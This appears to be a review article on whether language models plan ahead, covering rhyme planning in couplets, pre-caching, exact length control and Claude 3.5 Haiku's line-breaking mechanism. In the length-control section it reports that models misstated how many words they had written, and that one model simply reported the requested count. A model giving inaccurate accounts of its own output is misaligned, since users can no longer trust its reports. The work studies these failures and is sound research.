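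Transcoders raise a similar problem. When Jacopin steered models just before the rhyme word, the strength of the effect depended more on the transcoder than on the model, and Qwen3 0.6B responded more strongly than Qwen3 1.7B. Hanna and Ameisen used a separate set of transcoders for each size of Qwen3, so the transcoders could account for some of the improvement they saw in larger models. They cannot account for all of it, because larger models were also better at choosing "an" correctly and completing a rhyme, and neither measurement requires a transcoder.

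The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on most measures of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's article test, however, the base versions of Qwen3 chose "an" slightly more often than the tuned versions. The tuned versions did better at choosing "is" before "1", a task that involves arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each version does best on the kind of text it trained on.

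Nainani and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. The base model also formed plans on those 13 tasks, but some were for the wrong word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning and does not create it. The comparison favours the tuned model, because they selected only tasks that the tuned model had solved.

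Tuning may improve couplets partly by making the model more likely to treat the prompt as a request for one. Jacopin found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given one line, but rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet. A base model that doesn't rhyme may be continuing the line as something other than a poem. Maar and colleagues began each prompt with "A rhyming couplet:", which names the form but gives a base model no example to follow.

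Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might be slow to develop in training. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text still contains "an", so the model can still predict "accountant" next. Failing to plan therefore increases its loss only slightly. When a model trains on its own outputs, as in many forms of reinforcement learning, a bad early word stays in the text and can spoil the rest. Such training may favor planning more strongly, but none of the couplet experiments separates its effect from that of the rest of instruction tuning.

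### Do the verdicts conflict?

The three groups asked different questions about different sets of models.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 models from four families, 1B to 32B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Gemma 2 2B |
| What the model must represent | A rhyme family | The sounds of a rhyme | A specific word |
| Test of whether it shapes the line | Does the line lead back to the rhyme family when the first line is gone? | Does the steered line lead to the new rhyme better than the original line? | Does suppressing the word's features change the words before it? |
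| Verdict on couplets | Forward and backward planning in all models | Forward planning, little backward planning | Improvisation |

Nainani and colleagues' conclusion about Gemma 2 2B is compatible with that of Maar and colleagues because the two groups use different standards for planning. Nainani and colleagues found features for sounds like "et", but their test counts a feature as evidence of planning only if it strongly promotes the exact word that the model later writes. Maar and colleagues would accept a representation of the rhyme family. A model could therefore represent the sound its line must end with, select "habit" only at the last moment, and count as planning by Maar and colleagues' standard but not by Nainani and colleagues'.

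Maar and colleagues also found only weak planning for specific words. They tried to steer two models towards "night" or "light" after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words fit the rhyme, so the experiment tests whether the model has selected a specific word. Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than it changed the choice of rhyme family. Planning for a sound may therefore appear in smaller models than planning for a word.

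The conflict with Hanna and Ameisen is harder to explain, because both groups tested Qwen3 8B and 14B and looked for a rhyme sound. One group concludes that the steered line prepares for the new rhyme, while the other finds no clear sign that it does. The groups steered the models differently and gave them different context for predicting the last word. A line could make "light" more likely than chance when the model is given only that line, yet add little to its probability when the model is also given the first line.

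To settle this, researchers could steer Qwen3 14B with each group's method, using the same first lines and target rhymes. They would then remove the last word from the original and steered lines and measure the total probability the model assigns to words in the target rhyme family. They would measure it once with the first line and the steering in place, as Hanna and Ameisen did, and once with neither, as Maar and colleagues did.

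If the steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does, but only when the first line and the steering are absent, both groups measured the model correctly. The steered line would then contain a modest amount of preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's test could not detect. If the result instead depends on how the researchers steered the model, the disagreement comes from the interventions. Steering with transcoder features may convey too little of the rhyme, or steering with averaged activations may convey the subject as well as the rhyme. A second steering vector, built from lines that mention night and light but end in other sounds, would help separate these two possibilities. If it also produced lines that lead to "light", the subject would explain the result at least as well as the rhyme.

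The same experiment could measure how far ahead the model prepares for the rhyme. Researchers could remove the last two words of each line, then the last three, and so on, and have the model finish the line without seeing the first line of the couplet. If the steered line's advantage disappears once "golden" is removed, the model prepared for "light" only one word in advance. If the advantage remains when half the line is missing, the rhyme shaped much more of the line than the evidence from Qwen3 suggests.

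## If a coming word can be read inside a model, is the model using it?

A model often doesn't use a coming word that can be read inside it. In large models from three families, a probe can read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui changed those activations, only one of the 14 models they tested changed its rhyme. The others still relied on the last word of the first line for the rhyme. This result also casts doubt on earlier studies of ordinary text, some of which count anything a probe can read as a plan.

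### Reading ahead in ordinary text

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single activation reveals about the tokens after the next one. In their main example, GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They take the activation at "in" and insert it into the model's run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then writes "New York City", the activation carried enough information to make it produce that phrase.

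Ordinary prompts revealed little about the later tokens, so the researchers replaced the prompt with ten vectors trained to reveal as much as possible. Up to 48% of the later tokens then matched the model's own continuation, compared with 20% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other. The match rate was highest in the middle layers, and it rose from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident.

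These figures probably overstate what one activation holds. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which tend to be the easier parts of a text. They also supplied the words in between, so when the model had to produce "York", its input already included "New".

They did not call this planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, do use the word. They trained small probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six traits of the coming reply:

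- its length
- the number of steps in a solution
- the animal in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model would take the factually right side on a claim

The probes beat chance on all six in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even on data from other sources. Larger models within a family were easier to predict.

Some of these traits follow from the question alone. A model is likely to get a hard medical question wrong whatever reply it has planned, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the mistake. Dong and colleagues found that their probes worked well at the start of a reply, worse in the middle and better again near the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, then word-by-word writing, then a clearer plan. But they reused the probes from the prompt. Those probes may have failed in the middle only because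 the model represented the same information differently there. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences the reply.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a model can hold information without using it, and they tested this on the story task. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe applied to the last activation of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals would appear. The probe scored highest on Llama 3 8B, at 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer.

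They then replaced that activation, at every layer, with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. Llama 3 8B, the only model that both groups tested, was affected more than the rest.

This experiment changed only one position. The model could still attend to the original first sentence and pick an animal to suit it, so a choice spread over several tokens might have survived. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that there was such a choice, because the words before the animal would fit almost any animal. For example, one continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but "mouse" or "puppy" would also have fit.

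### Stored for later, or needed anyway?

A model may also use earlier information that it did not store for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two cases. In *pre-caching*, a model computes something that does not help with the next word but will help with a later one. This leaves less computation for the next word, because the model does a fixed amount at each position. In the other case, which they call *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs for the next word, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too.

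Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching, because an error on a later word also adjusts the earlier calculations that fed into it. Let ℓ*ⱼ* be the error in the prediction made at position *j*, and θ*ᵢ* the model's weights as it applies them at position *i*. Training then follows the sum

Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*≥*ᵢ* ∂ℓ*ⱼ*/∂θ*ᵢ*

Terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while terms with *j* > *i* encourage computation that helps later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the *j* > *i* terms. These models can leave breadcrumbs, but their training doesn't encourage pre-caching. The performance gap between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

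They first built an artificial task that requires it. At each position the model receives a random number *x* and usually just has to return it. Occasionally it must return the sum of sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small model, so it does better to compute each one when the number arrives. The ordinary models learned to do this, while the myopic ones did little better than a model that always answers zero. The ordinary models learned it even when the sum was required only 1% of the time and each stored sine had about a 90% chance of going unused.

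Ordinary English gave a different result. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models and measured their average error in predicting the next token. The ordinary model scored 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could not see earlier words 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words. The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next word but let it read the ordinary model's stored activations. It scored 3.26, so preparing for later words added very little to the ordinary model's error on the next one.

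Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. All these figures are averages over short stretches of ordinary text, where few words need preparation, so they do not show what a model does when it writes a couplet.

Breadcrumbs can also be plans. In the earlier example of "an accountant", the representation of the noun helps with the very next word, so it does not need pre-caching, yet it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The sound of a rhyme, by contrast, rarely helps a model choose the first word of the next line. However, the model may record the whole word "fright" at the line break simply because recent words help predict what follows, and it could then use that record to choose a later rhyme.

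### What training on finished text rewards

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that pretraining on finished text, where the model always sees the correct earlier words, can prevent it from learning to look ahead. They demonstrate this with a puzzle whose prompt describes a network of several separate paths leading out from a central point and names the end of one path as the goal. The model must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

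Only the first step involves a choice, because after it each point leads to exactly one other point. The easy way to choose is to trace the path back from the goal. When a model learns to predict the second step, the training text has already supplied the correct first step, so the model only needs to look up which point comes next. It soon learns to do this and can then fill in every later step without considering the goal.

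That leaves the first step, which is hard to learn by itself. To get it right, the model has to trace the whole path back, and training doesn't reward tracing only part of it. Models that fitted their 200,000 training examples perfectly still picked the first step at random in new networks, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end.

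The puzzle was well within the models' abilities. Even models without pretraining learned to solve it when they trained on answers written backwards from the goal. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also worked on some of the easier networks.

A couplet offers a similar shortcut. Once the training text reaches "His hunger was like a starving", a model can predict "rabbit" with little error, even without having planned it, so little training signal remains to encourage pre-caching.

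The puzzle is an extreme case, though, because only the full trace reveals the first step, while a poet's early words often give some hint of what follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same weakness would make models write stories with contrived endings. There is also evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to look further ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's activations reveal about later tokens before it writes the next one. On an artificial grammar, the activations mostly contained information about the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, they also contained a good deal of information about tokens further ahead, even in models trained only to predict the next token. The range of this information therefore depends on the task, but the measurement, like a probe, does not show that the model uses it.

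### What is stored at the line break

Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read inside a model with what the model uses. They studied couplets completed by Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets on varied subjects, and Ma and Rui deleted the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained rhyme probes on 1,000 of the couplets and tested them on the other 200.

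The same kind of probe, run on ordinary text as a control, became steadily less accurate as the target moved further away, and eight tokens ahead it did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In the couplets the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately. Models therefore do not carry this much information about distant words in every kind of text. The higher accuracy in couplets still does not show that they have chosen a rhyme, because the first line already reveals what sound the second must end in, and ordinary prose has no such clue.

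The position of the information is more informative. In the largest models, a probe did much worse at the first word of the second line than at the line break before it, whereas it should have done better if the model gathered clues about its ending as it wrote. In Gemma 3, the probe's advantage at the line break grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage. Ma and Rui conclude that larger models concentrate information about the rhyme at the line break, but note that attention may have copied it there without anything later using it.

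The researchers used activation patching on five pairs of prompts. The first lines in each pair differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Both prompts then begin the second line with the same words, here "and hoped that". When the researchers copied the activation for "fear" into the "fright" prompt, one model continued with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The words in the other pairs are also similar in meaning, such as "grief" and "pain", so a switch to the new rhyme is hard to explain by a change of subject. The results of the steering experiments in the previous section were easier to explain that way.

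The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when the activations were replaced at every layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Each figure comes from 100 lines, 20 for each pair.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
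| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only model whose rhyme changed when the line break was replaced. Ma and Rui also replaced one layer at a time to see where the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, replacing the last word changed the rhyme and replacing the line break did not. Around layer 30 of 62, the line break's effect overtook the last word's, and at layer 33 a change at the line break redirected 63% of the lines. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the last word kept its influence through all the layers. The rhyme can be read at the line break in these two models, but they use the last word itself when they write.

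The patching results come from very few prompts. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% interval for the 63% average runs from 48% to 78%. However, steering showed the same difference between models with ten rhyme families and 100 training prompts for each. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme 85–95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B and had no clear effect in the other two large models. This difference is therefore unlikely to be due to an unusual choice of five pairs.

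Nobody has explained why this one model differs. The tokenizer alone does not explain it. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the line break, whereas the Qwen3 and Llama 3 tokenizers join them into one token, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also have a separate line-break token and do not respond at the line break. A general threshold of 27 billion parameters does not explain it either, because Llama 3.1 70B shows no effect, and Maar and colleagues could steer the smaller Gemma 2 9B from the line break.

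The near-zero results also don't show that the model ignores the line break. When a researcher changes only the line break, the original rhyme word stays in place and conflicts with it. The model may rely on the rhyme word when the two conflict but use both when they agree. A fairer test would change the rhyme word while holding the line break at its original value. If Qwen3 32B still switched as often, the copy at the line break would have no visible role.

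### The five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui also looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that bring the rhyme to the line break. They ranked attention heads by how strongly each one attends from the line break back to the last word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word.

Replacing the output of a single head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect. Replacing the output of the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. To isolate the route more strictly, the researchers then changed only the last word of the first line, recorded what the five heads passed to the line break as a result, and inserted just that into an otherwise unchanged run. The rhyme changed in 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

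Adding more heads lowered the result, to 32% with fifteen. The 90% is also a ratio of two rates from the same five pairs, and its interval extends beyond 100%. There is good evidence that a few heads carry most of the rhyme, but tests with other rhymes might identify slightly different heads.

### Planning sites in small models

Jacopin's April 2026 paper describes a pattern it calls *prolepsis* (Greek for "anticipation"), in which a model's early layers determine an answer, attention carries it forward, and no later layer corrects it. The paper tests Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its first version reported that these models have a planning site like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a note added in July withdraws that part of the claim.

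In the main example, Gemma has to supply the last word of a four-line poem after "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and activated one for "around" at each token in turn. This raised the probability of "around" to 46% at the last token, but left it near 5 in 100 million at every other token.

The sharp peak resembles the one in Claude, but Claude's was at the line break, a line before the rhyme. Here the intervention worked only immediately before the model wrote the rhyme, so the result is not evidence of planning. According to the July note, interventions at the line break had no effect in either model in further tests, and the paper now calls the effective position a "commitment site".

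Even there, success was inconsistent. Across 136 combinations of poem and replacement rhyme in Gemma, the final token was the most effective position 70% of the time. But the new word reached a probability of 10% or more in only nine combinations, and in 98 its probability stayed below one in a million.

The corrected result agrees with Ma and Rui, who also found no effect at the line break in small models. The two papers got different results from activation patching, but they used different methods and criteria for success. Jacopin replaced the activation at the end of the prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which left the original rhyme word available to later layers, and counted a success only if one particular word became the most likely. This never happened. Ma and Rui replaced the rhyme word itself and accepted any word with the right sound, and they redirected 37% of lines in Gemma 3 1B and 59%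 in Llama 3 1B. Jacopin's failure is therefore only weak evidence that patching can't reveal how a model rhymes.

Jacopin also gives a good example of information that a model does not use. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, suitable rhyme words appear among the likely outputs but fade before the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they persist to the end. Llama has 16 layers and Gemma has 26, so Jacopin hypothesizes that a model needs more than 16 layers to keep a rhyme until the output. But the two models differ in many ways besides depth, and the 59% that Ma and Rui report for Llama 3 1B is evidence against the hypothesis, since a model of that size evidently can keep a rhyme until the output in some prompts.

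### Does looking back count as planning?

Qwen3 32B goes back to "fright" when it needs a rhyme. This could count as forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, but that condition is easy to meet. A model that has to end a story with the name of its first character also depends on an activation from many words earlier, and few people would say it had planned the name.

Moving the sound of "fright" to the line break does not make it a plan either. The five heads in Gemma 3 27B may only copy the sound from one token to the next, so that the model uses the copy instead of the original when it produces later words. The evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger because the model had active features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

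A model that looks back could still be planning. It might look back at "fright" at every word of the second line, work out a suitable ending and choose the next word to fit it. It would be rebuilding the plan at each step instead of storing it, but the line could be just as well prepared. The better test is how early the rhyme starts to affect the choice of words, and whether those words make the rhyme easier to reach. The larger Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied start looking back only about halfway through the line, which leaves room to prepare a short phrase but not to build the whole line around its ending.

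Ma and Rui's patching cannot settle this, because their prompts fix the opening of the second line and they score only the rhyme. They could let Gemma 3 27B write the whole second line and check whether patching at the line break changes the line's first few words.

A simpler experiment would show whether the line break holds a chosen word or only a sound. The activation there depends only on the preceding text, so it is identical whenever the first line is the same. A researcher could randomly sample the second line 100 times from the same first line. If the endings were split among "night", "light" and "sight", the activation at the line break cannot have fixed the word. If nearly all of them were "night", even when the words in between varied, the model may have chosen it in advance, though "night" might also be the obvious rhyme for that subject. Changing the activation at the line break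 without changing the first line would then show whether the choice was stored there.

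## How does a model keep to an exact length?

A length limit restricts where the whole text can stop, not just one word as a rhyme does. Most models tested in 2025 rarely hit an exact word count unaided, and many did far better when they wrote a running count into the text. Researchers have traced a model's computation in detail for only one length task, breaking lines at a fixed width. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by estimating how many characters are left in the line and checking whether the next word fits.

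### What a writer has to count

| Task | What the writer must count | How early the ending needs preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at exactly 50 words | Words so far | In the last sentence, which must finish on word 50 |
| Fill lines 50 characters wide | Characters in the current line | One word ahead |
| Write a 10,000-word story | Words so far, roughly, and how much of the plot remains | From the start |

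A model that loses count can miss a 50-word target even if it plans well. A rough count is enough for a 10,000-word story, but a model that resolves the plot after 4,000 words can reach that length only by padding.

### Exact word counts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 10,800 requests in English and Chinese, with lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). A third of the requests set an exact length, and the rest set a maximum or a minimum. For exact lengths, the score depends on the relative error *d*, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length:

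score = 100 × e^(5*d*) if the text is too short, or 100 × e^(−2*d*) if it is too long

A model asked for 1,000 words scores 37 if it writes 800 and 67 if it writes 1,200. The longer text scores higher because a reader can cut the extra words.

The best model, o3-mini, scored 75.4 and missed the exact length by 13% on average. GPT-4o missed by 31%. Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60. Maximum lengths were much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90.

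Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to state how many words they had written. In the examples they present, models wrote too much when asked for short texts and too little when asked for long ones. Their stated counts hid these errors by being too low for the short texts and too high for the long ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its text had a different length, so it seems to have based its count on the request.

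*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small models estimated their own output length less accurately as the text grew. Among the Qwen3 models, those that estimated better also kept closer to the requested length. This fits the idea that models miss the requested length because they count poorly, but a stronger model might simply be better at both estimating length and keeping to it.

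Xie and Lee (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*. They asked for passages of exactly *N* words, with *N* between 1 and 1,000. In a second version of the prompt, the model had to count down as it wrote, as in "3 Birds 2 sing 1 loudly 0". They removed the numbers before measuring the length.

| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, with countdown | Average error, plain request |
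|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 129 words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 618 words |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 168 words |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 34 words |

With a countdown, the model does not have to keep track of a total, because each number follows from the one before. GPT-4.1's improvement therefore suggests that its earlier errors came mostly from losing count. The improvement does not show that the model can prepare a good ending, since a passage that stops mid-sentence at zero still has the right length. On a separate set of questions, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's exact-length rate from 9.7% to 74.9% but lowered its quality score from 4.8 to 4.1. When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with a countdown, the quality score rose to 5.3 and 66.9% of the answers had the exact length.

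Xie and Lee also report that models miscount even short sentences, with average accuracy below 20% on ten-word sentences. But they asked how many "tokens" the sentence contained and marked the answer by counting words, so some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable counts of something other than words.

Written reasoning lets a model count before it answers, which may explain o4-mini's 41.6% on plain requests. But its effect varies between models. In *LIFEBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for exact lengths rose from 55.4 to 61.3 with reasoning, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 48.4 to 44.0. In its reasoning, Claude wrote a draft, counted the words and revised, which helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the countdown raised the average error from 34 words to 347, because the model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few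 numbers.

A program can do the counting for the model. In one example from *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), the model must write a sentence of exactly 82 characters. At each step, the program gives the model the number of characters left and allows only tokens that fit. The model still has to choose words that finish the sentence in the remaining space.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-5.5's high pass rate on single formal rules suggests that newer models are more reliable at keeping to short exact lengths, though that rate is an average over many kinds of rule.

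### Very long texts

In *LIFEBench*, no model consistently scored above 40 when asked for 4,096 or 8,192 words. A score of 40 is about what a text gets for being 18% too short. Some of these failures had little to do with counting. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of outputs on average avoided the task, for example by refusing or ending early. Zhang and colleagues also asked for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly the model's maximum output if that was lower. Only seven models reached the target, even when counting just the longest tenth of each model's outputs.

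*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on short stories. The table gives the average length of the stories as a percentage of the length requested.

| Model | 1,000–4,000 words requested | 8,000–12,000 words requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 139% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111% | 109% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 112% | 37% |

All four models wrote too much when asked for shorter stories, but only the two Gemini models wrote far too little when asked for longer ones. These averages can hide large errors, because a story at 50% of the requested length and one at 150% average out to 100%.

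Meeting the requested length is also weak evidence that a model prepared its ending well. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B came fairly close to the requested length at 8,000 to 12,000 words, but the quality of its stories dropped sharply. Rajendhran and colleagues then trained it on stories of up to 4,000 words, with a penalty for missing the requested length. The trained model wrote much better long stories but reached only 72% of the requested length.

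For still longer texts, *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models were reasonably accurate for targets below 10,000 tokens and consistently fell short of longer ones. Its tests included older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there is less evidence on the newest models. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, limits briefs to 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra's briefs were three times as long without the limit, but staying under a maximum is easier than hitting a target.

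### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Old emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model must work out the width from earlier lines and start a new line whenever the next word would not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

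In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line has 42 characters and ends in "called", and the next word should be "aluminum". That word needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it.

Claude first estimates how many characters of the line it has used, using token lengths it learned in training. Attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break and estimate how many tokens have followed it. They multiply that number by about four characters, the average length of a token, and adjust the result if the tokens are unusually long or short. For example, ten tokens would give an estimate of 40 characters, which might rise to 42 if the tokens are slightly long. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, but a probe trained on the activations after that layer still has a typical error of about five characters.

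The model represents the character count as a position on a twisting curve in its activations, rather than as one number that grows along the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that mark out this curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap, so the strengths of two or three active features together indicate the position. To represent 150 counts along a straight line, the model would have to place them so close together that they would be hard to tell apart, or use very large activations.

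The model stores the width at the line breaks, where each token carries a similar representation of the length of the line it ends. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

Claude compares the count with the width using *boundary heads*. An attention head compares the activation at the current token with those at earlier tokens and attends most to the ones that match best. A boundary head rotates the two curves so that each count matches a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17, so the model combines about three heads, each tuned to a different distance, to estimate the space left. In the example, that is 50 − 42 = 8 characters.

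In the last layers, Claude combines its estimate of the remaining space with the length of the word it expects to write. The two quantities lie along almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

| Characters written | Characters left | Characters needed for "aluminum" | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 12 | 10 | The word |
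| 40 | 10 | 10 | The word, which just fits |
| 42 | 8 | 10 | A line break |

A feature that detects words too long for the line makes the line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

### Testing the mechanism

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activations that represents the character count, Claude's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and barely changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with the average representation of other counts, which changed whether Claude broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the space left had a similar effect.

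Another test used the characters "@@", which in records of changes to computer code mark a place from which a reader might want to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the example without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break. Claude then became much less likely to break the line correctly. The researchers tried 180 character pairs. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were common in code.

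Other models have related representations. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features in open models that are tuned to position in the line, and found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the three main directions that carry the count sharply increased a model's errors at every width tested. Training on the task reduced the average error to 4.6 characters.

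### Does a model represent the length of its answer before it starts?

The line-break mechanism measures text that already exists. A model might also represent how long its whole answer will be, and Dong and colleagues found that probes could predict that length from the prompt. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues studied this in more detail in *How Much is Left?* (2026), training linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

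On school mathematics problems, the probe's predictions of the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were off by 42 tokens on average. Always guessing the median length was off by 59, and a simple calculation from the question's length and wording was off by about 51. Roughly half of the probe's advantage over the median guess could therefore come from detecting questions that need long answers. The probe could not have done much better, because repeated answers to the same question typically differed in length by 30 to 35 tokens.

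The estimate also changes as the model writes. In Qwen3 4B, it jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", as models often do when they reconsider a step. The model may have raised its own prediction of how much it will write, or the probe may simply have learned to associate the word "Wait" with long answers.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether this information can affect length by adding the probe's direction to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering. Steering one way reduced the average to 155, and steering the other way raised it to 283. The same method did not work reliably at two earlier layers.

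This is evidence that the direction can control length, but not that the model normally uses it to do so. Merzouk and colleagues make the same distinction and avoid calling the estimate a plan. They did not compare the direction with a random one, which might also have changed the length. They also steered at every token, so they may have made the model wordier at each step without changing any target it had set in advance.

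The mathematics problems did not specify a length either. If a prompt specifies exactly 200 words, the model can look back at "200" throughout its answer, as Qwen3 32B looks back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme. One could test this by giving a model two prompts that differ only in the requested length and swapping their activations at the last token. If each answer still had the length stated in its own prompt, the model would not be relying on an estimate stored at that token.

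### Is fitting a word into a line planning?

The line-break mechanism is mostly counting. Claude measures the length of the current line and compares it with the width it inferred from earlier lines. Neither step requires it to anticipate upcoming text.

Anticipating the next word adds a small amount of planning. If expecting "aluminum" causes Claude to start a new line and write the word there, this resembles choosing "an" before "accountant" and would count as both forward and backward planning. However, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the count and the space left, but not on the expected word, so the evidence for the word's role comes from the attribution graph and the arrangement of the activations. A direct test would replace "aluminum" with "tin" in Claude's activations at "called". "Tin" needs only five characters, including the space and full stop, so Claude should write it on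 the same line.

Even if that test succeeded, Claude would be predicting only one word ahead. The mechanism determines which line to put the word on, but the word is the one Claude predicts anyway. Earlier words are not chosen to make the line end neatly.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found another difference between line length and rhyme by using the Jacobian lens on 11 passages with fixed line widths. While the model was continuing a passage, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and in one passage the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore seems to break lines using a separate count from the one it uses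 to answer questions. The planned rhyme "fight", by contrast, did appear in the lens, and swapping it changed the line.

Stopping at exactly 50 words would require more planning than breaking a line, because the model would have to choose a last sentence that ends on the right word. Researchers could test for this planning by changing the model's estimate of how many words are left once it has written 40. A model that planned its ending should start a shorter or longer final sentence straight away, while one that only counted would carry on with the same sentence and stop in the wrong place.

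## What does search add to writing one word at a time?

Search helps most when a natural next word makes the rule hard to obey later. A model that never looks ahead will often choose that word. A program outside the model can avoid this problem by going back, keeping several drafts or having the model compare plans. With such help, even a model with 1 billion parameters can follow rules that it almost never follows alone. Models can also draft and revise on their own, but they vary greatly in how well they do it.

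### The ideal next word

An ideal constrained writer would never break the rule, and would produce the remaining texts in the same proportions as the model does. Melcer and colleagues define this target by removing every text that breaks the rule and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1.

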